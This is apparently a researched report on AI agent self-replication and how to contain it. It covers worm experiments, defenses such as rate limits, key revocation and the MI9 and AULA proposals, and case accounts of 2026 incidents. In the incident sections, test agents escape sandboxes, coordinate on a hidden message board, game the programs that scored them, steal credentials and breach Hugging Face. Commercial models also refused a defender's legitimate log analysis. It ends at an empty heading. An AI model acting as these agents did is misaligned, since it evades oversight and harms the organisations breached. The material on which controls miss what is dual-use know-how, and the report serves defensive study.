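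As with requests to spawn, the threshold is 1/p attempts per copy, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The table gives the threshold for each model.

| Model running the agent | Successful attempts | Targets per copy for a reproduction number of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6–19% | 5 to 17 |

The success rates in the top two rows, for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, apply only to the first generation. Both are commercial models whose weights the agents didn't have, so the agents installed a Qwen model instead. An outbreak that Opus started would continue with copies running Qwen, which succeeded in at most a third of attempts.

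The smaller Qwen model is arguably more worrying because it did better than the larger one and could copy itself using a single GPU. But at its 33% success rate, each copy would have to find more than three vulnerable machines with suitable hardware for the outbreak to keep growing. Palisade supplied the targets, so the success rates do not show how long that search would take.

Outside experts doubted that the result would carry over to real networks. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, criticized the test environments as soft. Another expert, Watkins, argued in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention. This objection is weaker for models small enough to run on one GPU, and a copy can also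 download its weights from a public website instead of from the attacking machine.

### Anthropic's test on cheap devices

Most homes and offices don't have a data-center GPU, but they do have televisions, cameras and routers, many of them poorly secured. On October 12, 2026, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study of whether AI models could spread among such devices. It reported that small models might be only months away from doing so.

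The main test used eight emulated Android devices, each with a connection deliberately left open and requiring no password. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 completed the sequence on all eight devices in four of five trials and on seven in the fifth, for a total of 39 out of 40 installations.

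However, GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. It stayed on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for a television. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's direction. Some were allowed to ask a larger model for help but could not make useful requests.

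Zhou and Freeman also found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. A 9-billion-parameter model could get a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The experiments therefore demonstrated the two parts of the threat in separate models, one that can manage the whole process and one small enough for modest hardware.

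The prediction that one small model will soon do both assumes that small models keep improving at their past rate. If they do, Zhou and Freeman expect models of up to 30 billion parameters to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They measured that rate with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many general tests. A general score may not predict well whether a model can finish this particular job without mistakes, and the devices in the test were easier to enter than most. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have guessed the summer of 2027.

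The models would also be extremely slow. Anthropic's researchers split one 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, which together produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At the speeds the researchers measured, preparing a new device to run a model would take an estimated 71 to 150 hours with the 26-billion-parameter model and 28 to 51 hours with a 9-billion-parameter one.

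### Is this self-replication?

Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, told Engadget that the term was "somewhat of a misnomer". A conventional worm puts a full copy of itself on each machine, whereas Anthropic's researchers split a model among several devices. Bailey thinks that in a real AI botnet (a network of hijacked devices), each device would probably run a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere. He expects such malware to appear, but not necessarily in the form that Anthropic described or with the same consequences.

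His objection fits the official definition of a worm, which requires the program to be self-contained. GLM-5.2 did not meet that requirement at all, because nothing it installed could have continued the spread without it. Guan and colleagues' worm met it only in part, because copies on machines without a GPU depended on models running elsewhere. If one GPU machine went down, though, others could take over.

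In Zhou and Freeman's test, shutting down the server that ran GLM-5.2 would have ended the spread. Their warning that a replicator of this kind would have no central point to shut off applies to a future worm in which the devices themselves run a sufficiently capable model.

Bailey was also unimpressed by the claim that AI makes malware adaptable. Mirai, the malware that infected the home devices in Çetin and colleagues' quarantine trial, already ran on many kinds of router and camera. But a person had to prepare a version for each type of chip, and Bailey agreed that having AI do that work would be new. He thought Anthropic had not shown this convincingly, because breaking into the emulated devices was trivial. He expects AI to change the costs of attack and defense more than the kinds of attack possible.

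He seems too strict in saying that an AI botnet would have to retrain its own models to be polymorphic, meaning able to change its recognizable features and its behavior. Guan and colleagues' worm wrote different attack code for different machines and sometimes altered its own program, without retraining the model.

### Whether an agent would copy itself unprompted

Guan and colleagues built their agent to spread, so their results measure its ability to spread but not whether an ordinary agent would try. Liu and colleagues came closer to testing whether one would. They gave a model limited resources, repeatedly threatened it with termination, and tested whether it deployed a complete working copy of itself on another machine without human supervision. Their stated aim was to identify dangerous failures in how models acquire resources and react to threats to their survival.

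In this scenario, the experimenters threaten to switch the model off, which gives it a motive to copy itself as well as an opportunity. The scenario can help show what a model might do under pressure, but a model could also take the threat as a hint about what it is expected to do. Copying in such a test would be weak evidence of how often agents copy themselves during normal work, without such a threat.

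### Starting agents through a permitted service

An agent with permission to start other agents can spread without breaking into anything. If the service supplies the model and the hardware, the agent only has to make a request, which normally succeeds. The replication tests above do not measure this route, but a simple calculation shows how fast agents could spread this way.

If each agent starts two others, and each new agent takes a minute to begin work and request two more, the tenth generation appears after ten minutes and has 1,024 agents. The service's limits on simultaneous agents or the customer's budget would probably stop the growth before then. Unlike worms, these agents are supposed to multiply, so a large number of them is not evidence that something has gone wrong.

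Recruitment can be faster still, because the other agents are already running. An agent might ask ten others to work on a problem, which is ordinary delegation if each does its part and stops. If the request also makes each of them recruit ten more, it spreads the way the email prompt does, but through a channel the operator has approved.

### How the speeds compare with Code Red

During the Code Red outbreak, the measured number of infected machines doubled every 23 to 37 minutes. The AI worms in these tests were much slower, as the table shows. The last two rows are estimates of how long one installation would take, excluding the time needed to find a device and break in.

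| Worm | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds at first |
| Code Red | 23 to 37 minutes |
| 9-billion-parameter model on TV boxes | at least 28 to 51 hours |
| 26-billion-parameter model on TV boxes | at least 71 to 150 hours |

Guan and colleagues' worm has no single doubling time because the number of copies grew roughly in a straight line at first and then slowed. Together, the copies infected one new machine every eight hours on average. Since growth slowed over the week, the worm must have reached half of the network in less than six days. At the calculated rate, a single machine infected with Code Red would have found a new victim about every 20 minutes, even though very few of the addresses it tried belonged to vulnerable machines, while every machine in Guan and colleagues' network was vulnerable.

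The linear growth is surprising, because twice as many copies should attack twice as many machines. One likely reason is that the copies shared a pool of GPUs, so more copies did not mean more processing power. The network was also small, so the copies soon had only the difficult machines left to attack. A worm that gained GPUs as it spread through a larger network might grow exponentially, so the experiment is a poor basis for estimating how fast such a worm would spread.

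Slow exponential growth can still produce a very large outbreak. At 28 hours per doubling, an outbreak would grow from one device to two million in about 25 days, or 21 doublings. Tom's Hardware calculated that this many infections would take about 6,300 years of agents' work and presented that as a reason for doubt, but the copies would work at the same time. At Code Red's measured rate, the same growth would take 8 to 13 hours if there were enough targets. The 25-day estimate assumes that every infected device can run the model by itself and that nobody removes any copies, so the real figure would probably be much longer.

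A worm also doesn't have to use a model for every step. Tom's Hardware describes a hybrid that runs ordinary code for routine work and calls a model only when something unexpected happens. Anthropic's researchers found that copies could leave notes for later copies, which then got better at the setup, according to Engadget. If the first copy needs 28 hours to work out how to use a certain type of television, later copies might reuse its solution in minutes. The worm would then slow down mainly when it reached an unfamiliar type of device.

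## Do rate limits and quarantine work against AI agents?

The worm defenses of the 2000s relied on how worms behaved. A scanning worm contacted far more new addresses than an ordinary machine did, its copies were nearly identical, and each copy ran on a machine that somebody could disconnect. An AI agent may differ in all three ways, so a defense that would have stopped Code Red can fail against an agent that spreads much more slowly.

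### Contacts with new machines

A virus throttle depends on ordinary machines contacting few new addresses, but an agent doing legitimate work may contact many. Suppose someone asks an agent to compare prices at 40 online shops. The agent opens all 40 sites at once, and each page loads content from four other servers, which makes 200 new connections. That would fill a throttle's delay queue and cut off a machine doing harmless work. But an agent that edits code in a single repository may return to the same few services all day. A sensible limit therefore depends on the agent's job, just as Zeng and colleagues gave each program its own limit.

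A bigger problem is that a spreading agent may need very few contacts. Code Red had to try about 12,000 addresses for each machine it infected. In the test network that Guan and colleagues built, all 33 machines were vulnerable, so a copy on one machine could reach all the others with 32 contacts. A throttle would let that many through in about half a minute. Their worm took about eight hours to infect each new machine, so the throttle would barely slow it.

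Real networks have fewer easy targets, but it would still be hard to contain an agent by limiting its contacts. Sellke and colleagues' scan limit is safe only if an infected machine finds, on average, no more than one victim before reaching the limit. If one machine in 20 has a weakness the agent can use, the limit could be at most 20 contacts, which is too few for ordinary work. A limit of 5,000 contacts would let the agent reach about 250 such machines.

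Counting failed connections, as Schechter and colleagues proposed, doesn't help much either. Errors in the attack code caused most of the failed attacks by Guan and colleagues' worm. The target had usually answered by then, so the credit scheme would have credited the agent with a successful connection. To detect these failures, a defender would have to count rejected logins and malformed requests on the machines that receive them.

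### Code written for each target

Content filtering needs a signature that matches every copy, so it may fail against an agent that writes new attack code for each target. If it does, defenders have to block each infected machine separately. With Code Red, that would have left them 20 minutes to react instead of two hours.

Some of an AI worm's behavior does stay the same from copy to copy. Guan and colleagues report that their worm connected back to its other copies on unusual ports, added its own login keys to captured machines, and tried stolen passwords on one machine after another. A network monitor could look for all of these. However, the researchers deliberately did not try to conceal the worm, and they warn that a future worm could use its model to find ways to hide as well as to attack.

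Another possible signature is the model file, which is the same on every machine that runs the same version of an open-weight model. Legitimate users download that file too, so a match shows only that a machine has the model. A match would mean little on a researcher's workstation, but on a payroll server it would probably justify isolating the machine until someone had inspected it.

### Accounts, memory and scheduled tasks

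Disconnecting a machine may leave most of an agent in place. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the laptop where the agent started holds only part of the agent. The agent may also have a login to an email service, notes in an online memory store, and a task scheduled on a cloud service. After the laptop is disconnected, that task can still read the notes and continue with the same login. As Takashita's inventory of tools suggested, such a task can also survive a reset of the agent's context.

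Guan and colleagues built a worm that moves from machine to machine, and its copies sent any password they found to a shared store, where other copies could use it moments later. Isolating the machine where a copy found a password doesn't disable the password. The researchers also point out that surviving copies could retake machines that defenders had cleaned.

A quarantine has to cover the agent's accounts, credentials, memory and scheduled tasks as well as its machines. If it misses one of these, the agent can keep spreading, just as the worm in Moore and colleagues' simulations kept spreading through network paths that the filters didn't block.

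### What to limit instead

A harness, a provider or a network can count several things that agents do. Limiting only one of them is not enough, because each limit fails to prevent a different kind of harm.

| What to count | What a limit can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Endless loops, and large amounts of work by a family of agents on one account | A harmful action that needs little text |
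| Tool calls | Mass changes, such as thousands of edits or messages | One very damaging call |
| Spawns | Rapid growth in the number of agents | Recruiting agents that are already running |
| New destinations | Scanning, and sending data to unfamiliar places | Spread through services the agent already uses |
| Credentials issued | Spread into new accounts | Reuse of a credential the agent already has |

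A limit on tokens is probably the easiest to enforce for a hosted model, since the provider processes every token. But the number of tokens is a poor measure of harm, because an agent can delete a database with one short command and use a thousand times as much text to write a harmless report.

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitoring system that records an agent's internal steps, such as setting a goal or reading its memory, separately from actions, such as calling a tool, and coordination, such as starting another agent. Operators can write rules about sequences of these events. In one example, a rule is violated if no manager approves a bank transfer within 60 seconds. Other rules could limit how often an agent calls a group of tools or revises its plan.

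These rules work only if the agent's software reports the events. According to Wang and colleagues, frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI can report most of them, while OpenAI's development kit mainly reports actions. A monitor that receives only actions might record the start of a new agent as just another tool call. The system also lets some violations through when events arrive late, because its designers considered an undetected violation less harmful than stopping legitimate work by mistake. This is reasonable for a bank's daily business but risky for spawning, where a missed event can lead to many more.

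Some current products limit what an agent can reach. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, announced in September 2026, which confines each agent to a sandbox and can quarantine an agent that tries to leave it. If a policy change would let an agent use credentials somewhere new, NVIDIA's OpenShell software holds the change until a person reviews it. Salesforce has connected OpenShell to its messaging service, Slack, so a team member can approve or reject an agent's request there.

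Unlike limits on speed, limits on reach work just as well against an agent that spreads slowly. But they depend on the reviewer, and a reviewer who gets dozens of Slack requests a day may become as careless as the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

### When a provider runs the model

If an agent uses a hosted model, the provider can suspend the account or revoke the agent's access key. All copies of the agent, wherever they are running, stop reasoning once the provider stops responding to their requests.

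How quickly the provider has to act depends on how the copies share keys. If they all use one key, the provider only has to react once, as with content filtering, and revoking that key stops every copy even if their number doubles every minute. If each new copy uses a different stolen key, the provider has to find the keys one by one, as with address blocking. If each agent starts two others after a minute, the provider would have to revoke more than half of the new keys within their first minute of use to make the outbreak shrink.

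Revocation can also stop agents that did nothing wrong. If 50 agents share a key and one misbehaves, revoking the key stops the other 49 too. Giving each agent its own key avoids this but makes it harder to stop a whole family at once, unless the issuer records which agents belong together.

Provider controls such as refusals and rate limits don't work against a worm that runs an open-weight model on stolen hardware, because no provider receives its requests. Guan and colleagues call these controls "structurally irrelevant" to such a worm. That is correct for the worm they built, which they deliberately kept from using any commercial model keys it might have found on captured machines. A future worm could use such keys for extra capacity, and a provider that revoked them would slow the worm without stopping it.

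A worm on rented cloud servers doesn't need a model provider, but the cloud company can switch the servers off. Switching off the server can also stop a worm directed from a single server, as in Zhou and Freeman's test. Whether anybody can stop all the copies at once depends on what they share, such as a model, a cloud company or a controlling server.

### A worm on stolen hardware

The main disadvantage of a worm that runs its own model, compared with Code Red, is that it spreads slowly. Guan and colleagues found that their worm took about five days to reach half of the network, because it needed hundreds of requests to the model to attack each target. At that pace, the first copy would have found a new victim roughly every seven hours. By the βT < 1 rule, defenders would have had about seven hours to isolate each infected machine, compared with 20 minutes for Code Red.

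Seven hours is long enough for a person to investigate an alarm, but the test network had no intrusion detection software to raise one, so the experiment doesn't show how soon a company would have noticed the worm. The time available will also shrink as models get faster. If model requests became ten times as fast and still determined how quickly the worm spread, it would reach half of the network in about 12 hours, and the time limit for isolating a machine would fall to about 40 minutes.

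Guan and colleagues recommend two measures that work before anyone has detected the worm. One is network segmentation, which divides a network into small groups of machines and blocks most traffic between them. Their test network was not segmented, so every machine could reach every other, which they describe as a worst case. If each machine could reach only three others, and a quarter of all machines had a weakness the agent could use, each copy would make at most 0.75 new copies on average, and the outbreak would die out even if nobody reacted.

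The other measure is zero-trust access, in which every request needs its own authentication and authorization, even if it comes from inside the network. On many company networks, a captured machine can use its neighbors' services just because they share a network. Under zero trust, the worm needs a valid credential for each service, so it relies more on stolen passwords. Segmentation and zero trust are both weaker if one administrator's password works everywhere. NotPetya spread through Maersk partly by using such passwords. The researchers tested neither measure against their worm, so we don't know how much either would help.

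Anthropic's researchers add that copying a model requires a large and visible transfer. The model in the Toronto experiment fitted on an 80 GB GPU. Copying an 80 GB file would take about 11 minutes at one gigabit a second, and nearly two hours at a tenth of that speed. A network could rate-limit this traffic more easily than new contacts. If a company allowed ordinary machines to send each other 1 GB an hour without approval, copying 80 GB would take more than three days.

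But most copies of a worm may not need the file. Only five of the 33 machines in the test network were set up as GPU machines, and copies on the others sent queries to a model running elsewhere. These queries are small and go repeatedly to the same few addresses, so neither a limit on file size nor a virus throttle would affect them much.

The same arrangement gives defenders a short list of machines to isolate first, the ones with GPUs, because the other copies can't plan new attacks without a working GPU. The worm can switch from one GPU machine to another, so defenders have to isolate all of them. They also have to block connections to models outside the network, because Guan and colleagues assumed that the first copies would get their answers from machines the worm had captured elsewhere.

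### Enforcement outside the agent's reach

Guan and colleagues contained their own experiment by following the rule that "containment enforcement must reside in a privilege domain the agent cannot reach." A privilege domain is a part of a system with its own set of permissions. An agent that gains full control of a machine can change anything on it, including a virus throttle, a monitoring program or a counter in its own harness. The researchers saw some of the worm's changes to its own code get around security controls on the machine.

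They therefore put the controls on the computers that hosted the virtual machines, where the worm had no permissions:

- A filter blocked all traffic leaving the virtual machines unless a rule allowed it.
- A proxy supplied stored copies of software packages, so the worm seemed to have internet access.
- Further rules blocked other outgoing traffic from the laboratory's servers.
- A cryptographic check prevented anyone from accidentally starting the worm outside the test network.

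Another program continuously checked the rules and restored any that had changed. The researchers report that these precautions were enough, but they expect that experiments with more capable models will need more.

Worm researchers reached a similar conclusion when they moved throttles from PCs into network switches. For agents, the enforcement point could be a switch, the host of a virtual machine, a model provider, or a service that issues credentials. NVIDIA's platform can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent, which fits the rule well.

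Controls outside the agent can detect less of what it's doing. A network filter can detect that an agent has opened an encrypted connection to an email service, but not how many messages it sends. A proxy that holds the email password and sends messages for the agent can count them. The agent also never has the password, so it can't pass it to a copy of itself.

The rule has a practical limit, because what an agent can reach may change. If the agent captures a machine that stores an administrator's password for the host computer, it can also reach the filter on the host. Operators therefore have to protect the credentials for the controls at least as well as the controls themselves.

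### How to isolate a family of agents

If one agent misbehaves, the agents it started may have the same fault or malicious instructions. Wang and colleagues note that restricting a parent agent may require removing permissions from its descendants too, since the parent could otherwise use them to get around the restriction. They also suggest monitoring the parent more closely when one of its descendants breaks a rule.

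A sensible order for isolating the whole family would be:

1. Block new spawns and scheduled runs, so the family stops growing during the next steps.
2. Pause the agents and cut their connections from outside, then revoke their credentials. Revoking credentials first could trigger file deletion, as with the npm worm of May 2026.
3. Copy the agents' memories, conversations, logs and task lists to storage they can't change.
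4. Let a person decide which unfinished tasks to complete, hand to someone else, or compensate for.

The operator can do this only with a reliable list of descendants. A harness can record each agent it starts, but an agent may also recruit others through messages or leave a task on another service, and someone has to look for those separately. Logs that the agents could have altered are weak evidence, so whatever approves each new agent should also record it.

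Stopping an agent immediately can cause harm if its work is unfinished. Wang and colleagues give the example of a trading agent stopped halfway through a set of trades, which may leave the company exposed to losses that the remaining trades would have offset. Letting the agent finish avoids those losses but gives a malicious agent more time. Blocking the creation of new agents first makes this choice less urgent, because the remaining work then involves only existing agents.

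### Graduated containment and collective ceilings

MI9 tries to avoid an all-or-nothing quarantine by restricting an agent in four levels:

1. **Monitoring.** The agent continues, but the system records more of its activity and asks a person to approve risky decisions.
2. **Planning intervention.** The agent can finish its current task but can't set new goals until someone has reviewed it.
3. **Tool restriction.** The agent loses some tools or gets safer versions, such as permission to read a database but not change it.
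4. **Execution isolation.** The agent moves to an environment where its tools return realistic answers but have no effect outside.

The system chooses a level based on the violation and how much independence the agent normally has. It terminates the agent only if these levels fail. The fourth level also preserves evidence, because people can watch what the agent tries to do next without letting it do harm.

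This gradual approach suits an agent that has made a mistake or drifted from its task, but it is less suitable for one that is multiplying. At the second level, an agent whose current task is to start 500 helpers could still start them. If an agent is multiplying, an operator would do better to begin with the third level and immediately remove the tool it uses to start helpers.

Blycha and colleagues focus more on limiting the whole family in advance. Their proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), would register every agent under a person or organization legally responsible for it. Machine-readable legal documents would state what the agent may do, and a program called a legal interlock would check each action beforehand.

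An agent could copy itself only if the system registered the copy at the same time. The owner would set how many copies an agent may make, how many generations of copies are allowed, and which models and computers they may use. Each copy would get a credential derived from its parent's, with no more authority. One revocation could cover all the descendants.

Limiting each copy to its parent's authority doesn't limit the total. A hundred copies that may each spend $1,000 could together spend $100,000. AULA therefore adds ceilings for the whole family, which have the same purpose as the shared allowance in Telescript. It also limits how often the family may request human review. If the agents exceed that rate, the system reduces what they may do or stops them from making more copies until the responsible person has caught up. An agent can't approve requests from its own copies.

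Stopping agents from copying themselves when reviewers fall behind is a useful safeguard, because reviewers with a backlog are usually tempted to approve requests faster. However, one faulty agent that makes many unnecessary requests could block copying for its whole family. Such a false positive would be disruptive, but safer than allowing unlimited copying.

Neither proposal has had a realistic test. Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 invented scenarios. One language model wrote them, another from the same family produced the monitoring logs, and a model also judged the results. MI9 detected 99.8% of violations, compared with 94% and 69% for two combinations of existing tools. A convincing test would need company data and live agents, and the researchers acknowledge that theirs had neither. They report almost no false positives, but they calculated the rate as a share of alarms, so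 it doesn't show how often harmless actions would set off an alarm.

MI9 blocked only 58% of attempts while they were happening, which matters more for containment than how many it detected. If that rate applied independently to every attempt to spawn, an agent that made two attempts would have a reproduction number of 0.84, and one that made three would have 1.27. The scenarios covered many kinds of violation, so the real rate for spawning could be quite different, but the example shows why detecting nearly every attempt isn't enough for containment.

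There is even less evidence that AULA would work. Blycha and colleagues describe a simulation to compare different combinations of individual and collective limits, but leave it for future work. They also concede that AULA can't prevent an open-weight model from copying itself onto hardware outside the system. Banks, airlines and other participants could refuse to deal with an unregistered copy, which would hinder an agent that needs to pay for computing power but not a worm that steals it.

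Both systems must also satisfy the rule about privileges. MI9 receives its information through software connected to the agent's framework, and its designers say they have yet to test it against deliberate attacks. AULA's legal interlock normally runs beside the agent as a plug-in, but Blycha and colleagues say an operator can instead put it where the harness can't reach it. That placement seems essential if the agent might gain control of its machine.

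### Responses on the scale of the internet

Isolating an AI agent is much harder once its copies have spread to many countries and nobody controls all the machines. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which people could regain control only at extreme cost from those in which they couldn't regain it at all. To prepare for the second kind, it argues for investing in resilience immediately, so that an AI would have less to attack.

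In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme responses to an AI that was spreading worldwide and posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. He considered only measures with global reach that the United States might be able to take quickly on its own. None of the AI worms tested so far comes close to this scenario.

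Governments could try to shut down the internet by disabling either the systems that direct traffic between networks or the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organizations that run the central servers for domain names have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many networks store copies of the addresses, so names would keep working for a while, and an AI might not need names.

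Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. Vermeer counts more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of cables could probably disrupt most traffic. But private connections and satellites would remain, and in Moore and colleagues' simulations, a fast worm could spread through about 1% of paths. Disconnection might hinder a slower AI worm more, especially if it had to send large model files over the remaining connections.

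Shutting down the internet would cause enormous damage, because financial systems, public safety services, traffic control and industrial equipment all depend on it. It would also only contain the AI, not remove it. As Vermeer points out, people would then have to find and remove the copies without using the internet to coordinate.

A second option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse damages computers and power supplies. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The damage to computers is very uncertain, since a building with metal walls and no windows would reduce the pulse inside to about a tenth. Power grids could be severely damaged, and other countries might mistake the explosions for a nuclear attack and retaliate.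 He concludes that the method may not be viable.

The third option is to release other software against the AI. One type would copy itself widely and use up the computing power the AI needs, while another would look for copies of the AI and delete them. The second type resembles Reaper, which removed Creeper, but an advanced AI might resist removal, which Creeper did not do. The defensive program could also get out of control, so it would need its own limits on copying. Vermeer regards both types as speculative.

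Vermeer concludes that governments can't rely on any of the three options and should plan and coordinate before a crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a report on an exercise about advanced AI, illustrates one reason. Participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and found that they needed to know who or what was behind it before they could shape an international response. A government that can identify the machines involved also has less destructive choices. Vermeer's example is cutting power to a group of data centers.

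## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about containment?

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of real organizations. The companies ran the models without the safeguards that normally block hacking and relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet, but the sandboxes failed. The dates in the companies' reports show how long people took to notice the agents, stop them and repair the damage. The reports describe no agent that copied itself to another machine, so the incidents are evidence only about stopping agents that misbehave without spreading.

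### OpenAI's early warnings

OpenAI's agents could fetch software packages from a shared internal store, where agents that were supposed to work alone could also leave messages for one another. The first message OpenAI has found dates from May 12, when an agent asked for a file missing from its task. Later that month, an internal team noticed an agent using the store as a message board, along with some forbidden internet access.

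On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the store. A security monitor raised an alarm the next day, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must attack a program through one specified flaw. They found that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test.

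The agents continued for another week, until their traffic overloaded the store, which failed late on July 4. While investigating the failure, responders found an account and programs that agents had set up there. On July 5, OpenAI took the store offline, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store, without the old messages, was running early the next morning. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on July 7.

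The repair lasted less than two days. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they were exchanging messages. Patching the known flaws was not enough, because these agents could look for others. OpenAI also found that some of its models had learned during training to use improvised channels, and wiping the store could not undo that learning.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Responders identified the message board on June 27, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know about the board or its importance.

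### Recruitment through a shared board

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to study what the agents did next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them posted over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

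Many of the agents on the board had tasks that could not be solved as intended, and they were looking for a way to cheat the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. One agent started the board late on July 8 by asking for help. After three hours, 53 agents had posted, and after six hours, 76 had. On July 11, an agent showed that it could read files from Hugging Face's servers, and the share of the board's active agents working on the attack rose quickly from about 20% to over 90%.

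Agents were recruited by text here too, but a prompt that spreads between email assistants passes from one to the next, while every agent that looked at the board could read every post. A single message could therefore recruit hundreds, and isolating the agent that wrote it would have left the message in place. The board was a better target for quarantine, but OpenAI shut it down only on July 20, when it disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

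A limit on writing to the store might have revealed the problem much sooner. The part that held the main board contained about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it. Roughly 1.2 million were messages or fragments of files that agents had posted. Wijk and colleagues estimated after an initial inspection that less than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary package use. An agent that installs software has little reason to create thousands of entries, so a cap on entries per agent would have caused few false positives. OpenAI's new controls include alarms based on traffic volume.

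### Hugging Face's response

The agents first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11. They were running their own commands there by 16:07, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator access across several groups of servers. They eventually ran code in 41 of the environments that process datasets and copied four private code repositories.

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that had done most to coordinate the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but could not determine why. If they are right, the biggest single drop in the number of attackers came from something nobody has described as a containment measure.

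The intrusion continued after some of the agents stopped. Over the next 24 hours, the remaining agents collected more passwords and keys and downloaded Hugging Face's source code. The agents that stopped had already posted credentials on the board, and any agent still running could use them, so having fewer agents did little to limit what the others could reach.

Hugging Face's monitoring system uses a language model to separate serious alarms from routine ones, and it detected the intrusion by connecting several signals. On July 13, Hugging Face locked the agents out. It also had the cloud company Modal remove them from a customer's sandbox they had been using as a base. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, the agents had been inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days and had rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed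 one path.

Revoking credentials seems to have achieved most of the containment in the end. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, agents noticed that their keys had stopped working. One mistook the block for an overloaded service and decided to wait, and another told the board that its key was no longer valid.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) lists the repairs. The company closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It checked its public models and software packages and found no tampering. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its reaction.

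False positives from an approval check slowed Hugging Face's investigation during the emergency. The company wanted language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model on its own servers, and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. Hugging Face now advises others to have a model they can run themselves ready before an attack.

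Replacing a key does not take back data that someone has already copied with it, which is another case of the output commit problem. According to *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents accessed customer content in only five datasets, and the datasets' names suggest a connection with the hacking tests. But the agents also passed some private data through public repositories, where anyone could have downloaded it.

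### How OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents

Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, agents from a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in readable storage. They used the key to regain administrator access to the package store.

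OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC that day. By 14:43, agents were using stolen credentials to read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets. They took control of an underlying server at about 16:00 and created a new administrator account at 16:48. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alarm.

Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had stopped a week earlier, but the key they left behind still worked. Isolating the agents would also have required finding and replacing that key.

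On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that OpenAI's server name had appeared in its own investigation. This established the connection nine days after the agents first obtained Hugging Face's data and four days after Hugging Face's public statement. OpenAI made its own public statement on July 21. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had by then reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

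OpenAI's isolation measures took effect over ten days:

1. **July 19 and 20.** Responders stopped the running ExploitGym tests, blocked new ones, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and cut the research sandboxes off from the package store. At first they also blocked all outgoing network access from the sandboxes.
2. **July 23.** OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything running on the family of models behind the attack, and locked away the models' weights.
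3. **July 25.** It stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack, and of other models derived from it.
4. **July 29.** It found and shut down one more version of the model, which had been running with little traffic.

The last step shows the value of a reliable list of running copies. OpenAI owned all the hardware and still overlooked one version for six days after reporting that the family was shut down. Each use of a model needs separate clearance to restart, rather than all uses restarting on a single date. Each also has to run in a restricted environment with monitoring, review and limits on network access.

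### Anthropic's four incidents

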